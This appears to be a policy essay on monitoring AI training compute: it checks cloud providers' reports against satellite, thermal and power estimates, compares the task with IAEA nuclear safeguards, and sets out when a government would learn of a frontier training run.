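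SynMax flew a thermal drone over the building on March 9, 2026, and found the rooftop cooling equipment uniformly cold. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) concludes that the building was not running, although industry data listed it as operating since October.

Installed chillers show only that a building can cool its computers, so SynMax has the more direct evidence. But a building with just a few racks switched on might give off too little heat to stand out. Nebius's electricity meter would settle the question.

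### Checking a report against a site's power

A government that receives provider reports can compare them with the most computing that a site could deliver. Suppose that images suggest a site has 200 megawatts of IT power, and that it uses the same Nvidia chips as the Abilene calculation. Over a quarter of 90 days, or 2,160 hours:

- 200 million watts ÷ 2,090 watts ≈ 95,700 chips
- 95,700 × 2.53 ≈ 242,000 H100-equivalents
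- 242,000 × 2,160 hours ≈ 523 million H100-equivalent hours
- 523 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP

Epoch's estimates of a site's IT power are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That margin gives a range of about 370 million to 730 million chip-hours, or 2.7 × 10^27 to 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The range would be wider if analysts were unsure of the chip type. The FLOP figures assume the chips run at peak speed, so a training run at 30% utilization would perform 30% as many operations.

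This check can catch reports that overstate the computing done at a site and reports that leave a site out. If the provider says customers used a billion H100-equivalent hours at the site, that is almost certainly impossible. The provider may have counted differently, or some of the work may have taken place at a site it hasn't reported. An image can also reveal an unreported site directly, by showing a 200-megawatt data center that appears in no provider's report.

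The check can't detect a provider that lies about what its computers were doing. Suppose customers used 450 million hours, including 47 million for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and the provider reports all 450 million as inference. The report would pass because the total is correct. The provider could also leave out the run and report 403 million hours, because that total is within the range too.

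Inspectors with access to the site could check a provider's reports better than outside observers can. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors rerun parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours left over are too few for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters or similar sensors to estimate what the total chip-hours should be.

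Dean and Larsen propose a related system for developers. Each company would log the chip-hours, user and data for every job and publish a breakdown of the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the breakdown. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

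Even 6% is a lot of computing at a large developer. A company with a million H100-equivalents has 2.16 billion chip-hours in a quarter, and 6% of that is about 130 million. At 30% utilization, those hours would be enough for almost three runs of 10^26 FLOP.

### What nuclear inspectors do

Nuclear inspectors have combined declarations, images and visits for decades. Under agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), countries declare their nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors visit the plants, measure samples of the material, compare the results with the plant's records, and install seals and cameras. An agency team also studies satellite images, which can reveal an undeclared building or a change at a known one and give inspectors a reason to ask questions.

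The North Korean case shows how declarations, inspections and satellite images can be used together. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite images showed what looked like two undeclared waste sites. The IAEA asked to visit the sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in April the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise presume a violation when a country won't cooperate.

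Declarations also help inspectors decide where to look. Commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometers a day, and a human analyst can review about 100 of them, according to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024). By combining thermal and ordinary images, the study found that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again.

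Much of this could work for AI chips, which inspectors can count. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centers immediately, if countries let them in, to count the chips and install cameras that would show whether any were removed. They would rather track chips from the factory than hope to find secret data centers. Baker and colleagues also treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six main methods.

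### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The comparison with nuclear inspections does not extend to how the chips have been used. Making plutonium leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cotton swab years later. A training run leaves no such trace on the chips, and its product is a file that the developer can copy, move or delete. Most of the remaining evidence is in logs that the operator controls.

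The amount of compute that inspectors have to look for also keeps changing. For decades, the IAEA has treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year. backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, based on the reasoning that developers could safely publish better algorithms as long as governments monitored every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough.

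FLOP are also less uniform than plutonium, because some improve a model more than others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less than 10% as much compute for o1's reasoning training as for GPT-4o's pretraining, yet each operation in the reasoning training improved the model far more. An inspector who counted only total FLOP would underestimate the model's capabilities.

Nuclear accounting isn't exact either. A large reprocessing plant can separate about 8 metric tons of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's figure. This is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

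Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could restrict the use of AI chips without identifying each job. Inspectors would limit how much data could enter or leave each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, but it couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run.

Inspectors inside an AI company would also see trade secrets. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important evidence it had to leave out. The IAEA also keeps many details of its inspections confidential, so in both cases outsiders have to rely partly on the inspectors' judgment.

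### Following one training run

Suppose a cloud company builds the 200-megawatt site from the earlier calculation and rents it to a frontier developer. The company clears the land 24 months before the developer finishes a new model, and the first computers start working 20 months after the clearing. The developer then trains the model on half the chips, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes about seven weeks at 30% utilization. It releases the model two months after finishing it.

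Suppose the provider must also follow a rule combining two American proposals that never took effect. The provider must report large clusters six months before they start working, and must identify its customers and report their large training runs within 15 days. Unlike the original customer proposal, this rule covers American customers. The table shows when a government would learn each fact, counting from the day the model is finished.

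| Fact | Outside observation | Provider report |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 24 months before, if a permit or tip leads analysts to the land | 10 months before |
| Owner | 24 months before, from permits or loan documents | 10 months before |
| Power | 24 months before as a plan, and about 9 months before as an estimate from cooling equipment | 10 months before |
| Chips | About 4 months before, inferred from sales | 10 months before as a plan, and 4 months before as a count |
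| User | Before construction if loan documents name the tenant, otherwise perhaps never | 4 months before |
| Job and its size | 2 months after, as a rough estimate | Job about 1 month before, total size within 15 days after |
| Start and end | Perhaps never | Start about 1 month before, end within 15 days after |

Outside observers could know about the site more than a year before the provider had to report it. Land clearing is a fairly reliable first sign that a project will go ahead. Among projects totaling 136 gigawatts where SynMax had seen land clearing, it knew of only one cancellation, a 150-megawatt solar farm, although many of the others may not have had time to be canceled.

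The government could start comparing the provider's reports with outside observations 10 months before the model is finished. If the provider reported 100 megawatts but the cooling equipment suggested 200, officials would have several months to ask why before training began.

The provider learns of a training run far sooner than outside observers do, but by the 15-day reporting deadline, the run would already be about a third finished. At a site as large as Colossus 2, the same run could take only five days, so the report might arrive after the run had ended. To learn of the run before it started, the government would need advance notice from the developer or a rule requiring the provider to ask customers about their plans.

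If the developer used an existing site, outside observation would give no warning of the run at all.

### Are provider reports redundant?

No prominent tracker seems to argue that public evidence makes provider reports unnecessary, but several people and companies defend parts of that argument. SynMax advertises that it needs no insider access and charges only $1,000 for a drone visit. Knuhtsen and colleagues claim that anyone who reads every filing and studies the images can separate real projects from speculative ones. The Federation's author recommends that governments use satellite images to monitor data centers at home and abroad, though only as one tool among several. These methods require no new law and put no legal burden on providers.

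Regulation has costs, as David Sacks argued when he criticized the proposed 10^25 threshold. Public tracking is also improving quickly. The share of the world's AI computing at sites in Epoch's database tripled in about a year.

Supporters of provider reports reply that observing more sites doesn't reveal more training runs. Epoch's profile of Abilene, one of the best-studied sites, lists no computing jobs. Heim and colleagues want providers to identify large American customers as well as foreign ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* says a provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing the customer's proprietary details. Anthropic, which has its own interest in how governments measure AI development, says the world can't currently see what happens inside AI laboratories.

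Defenders of public tracking rightly answer that a provider report is only as reliable as the company that writes it, and that no American law can make Huawei report on Horinger. Customers can also disguise training jobs well enough to fool a provider's classifier. These are reasons to keep watching from outside, but they don't help outsiders identify who is using the computers or for what job.

The burden of basic reporting also looks small. On November 27, 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a yearly survey of every data center with at least 1 megawatt of IT capacity, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency expects 1,400 responses, each taking under nine hours and costing about $830, for a total of about $1.16 million. Checking customers and classifying their jobs would cost more, but only a few customers rent enough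 chips to need this scrutiny.

Public tracking is incomplete even for electricity use, which outsiders estimate better than anything except a site's location. The EIA says no source comprehensively measures how much energy data centers use. Its survey would collect figures for each facility, but Voltgrid News reports that the agency would publish only totals, under a confidentiality law. That law generally allows such data to be used only for statistics, so officials enforcing AI rules probably couldn't compare a site's answers with its satellite images.
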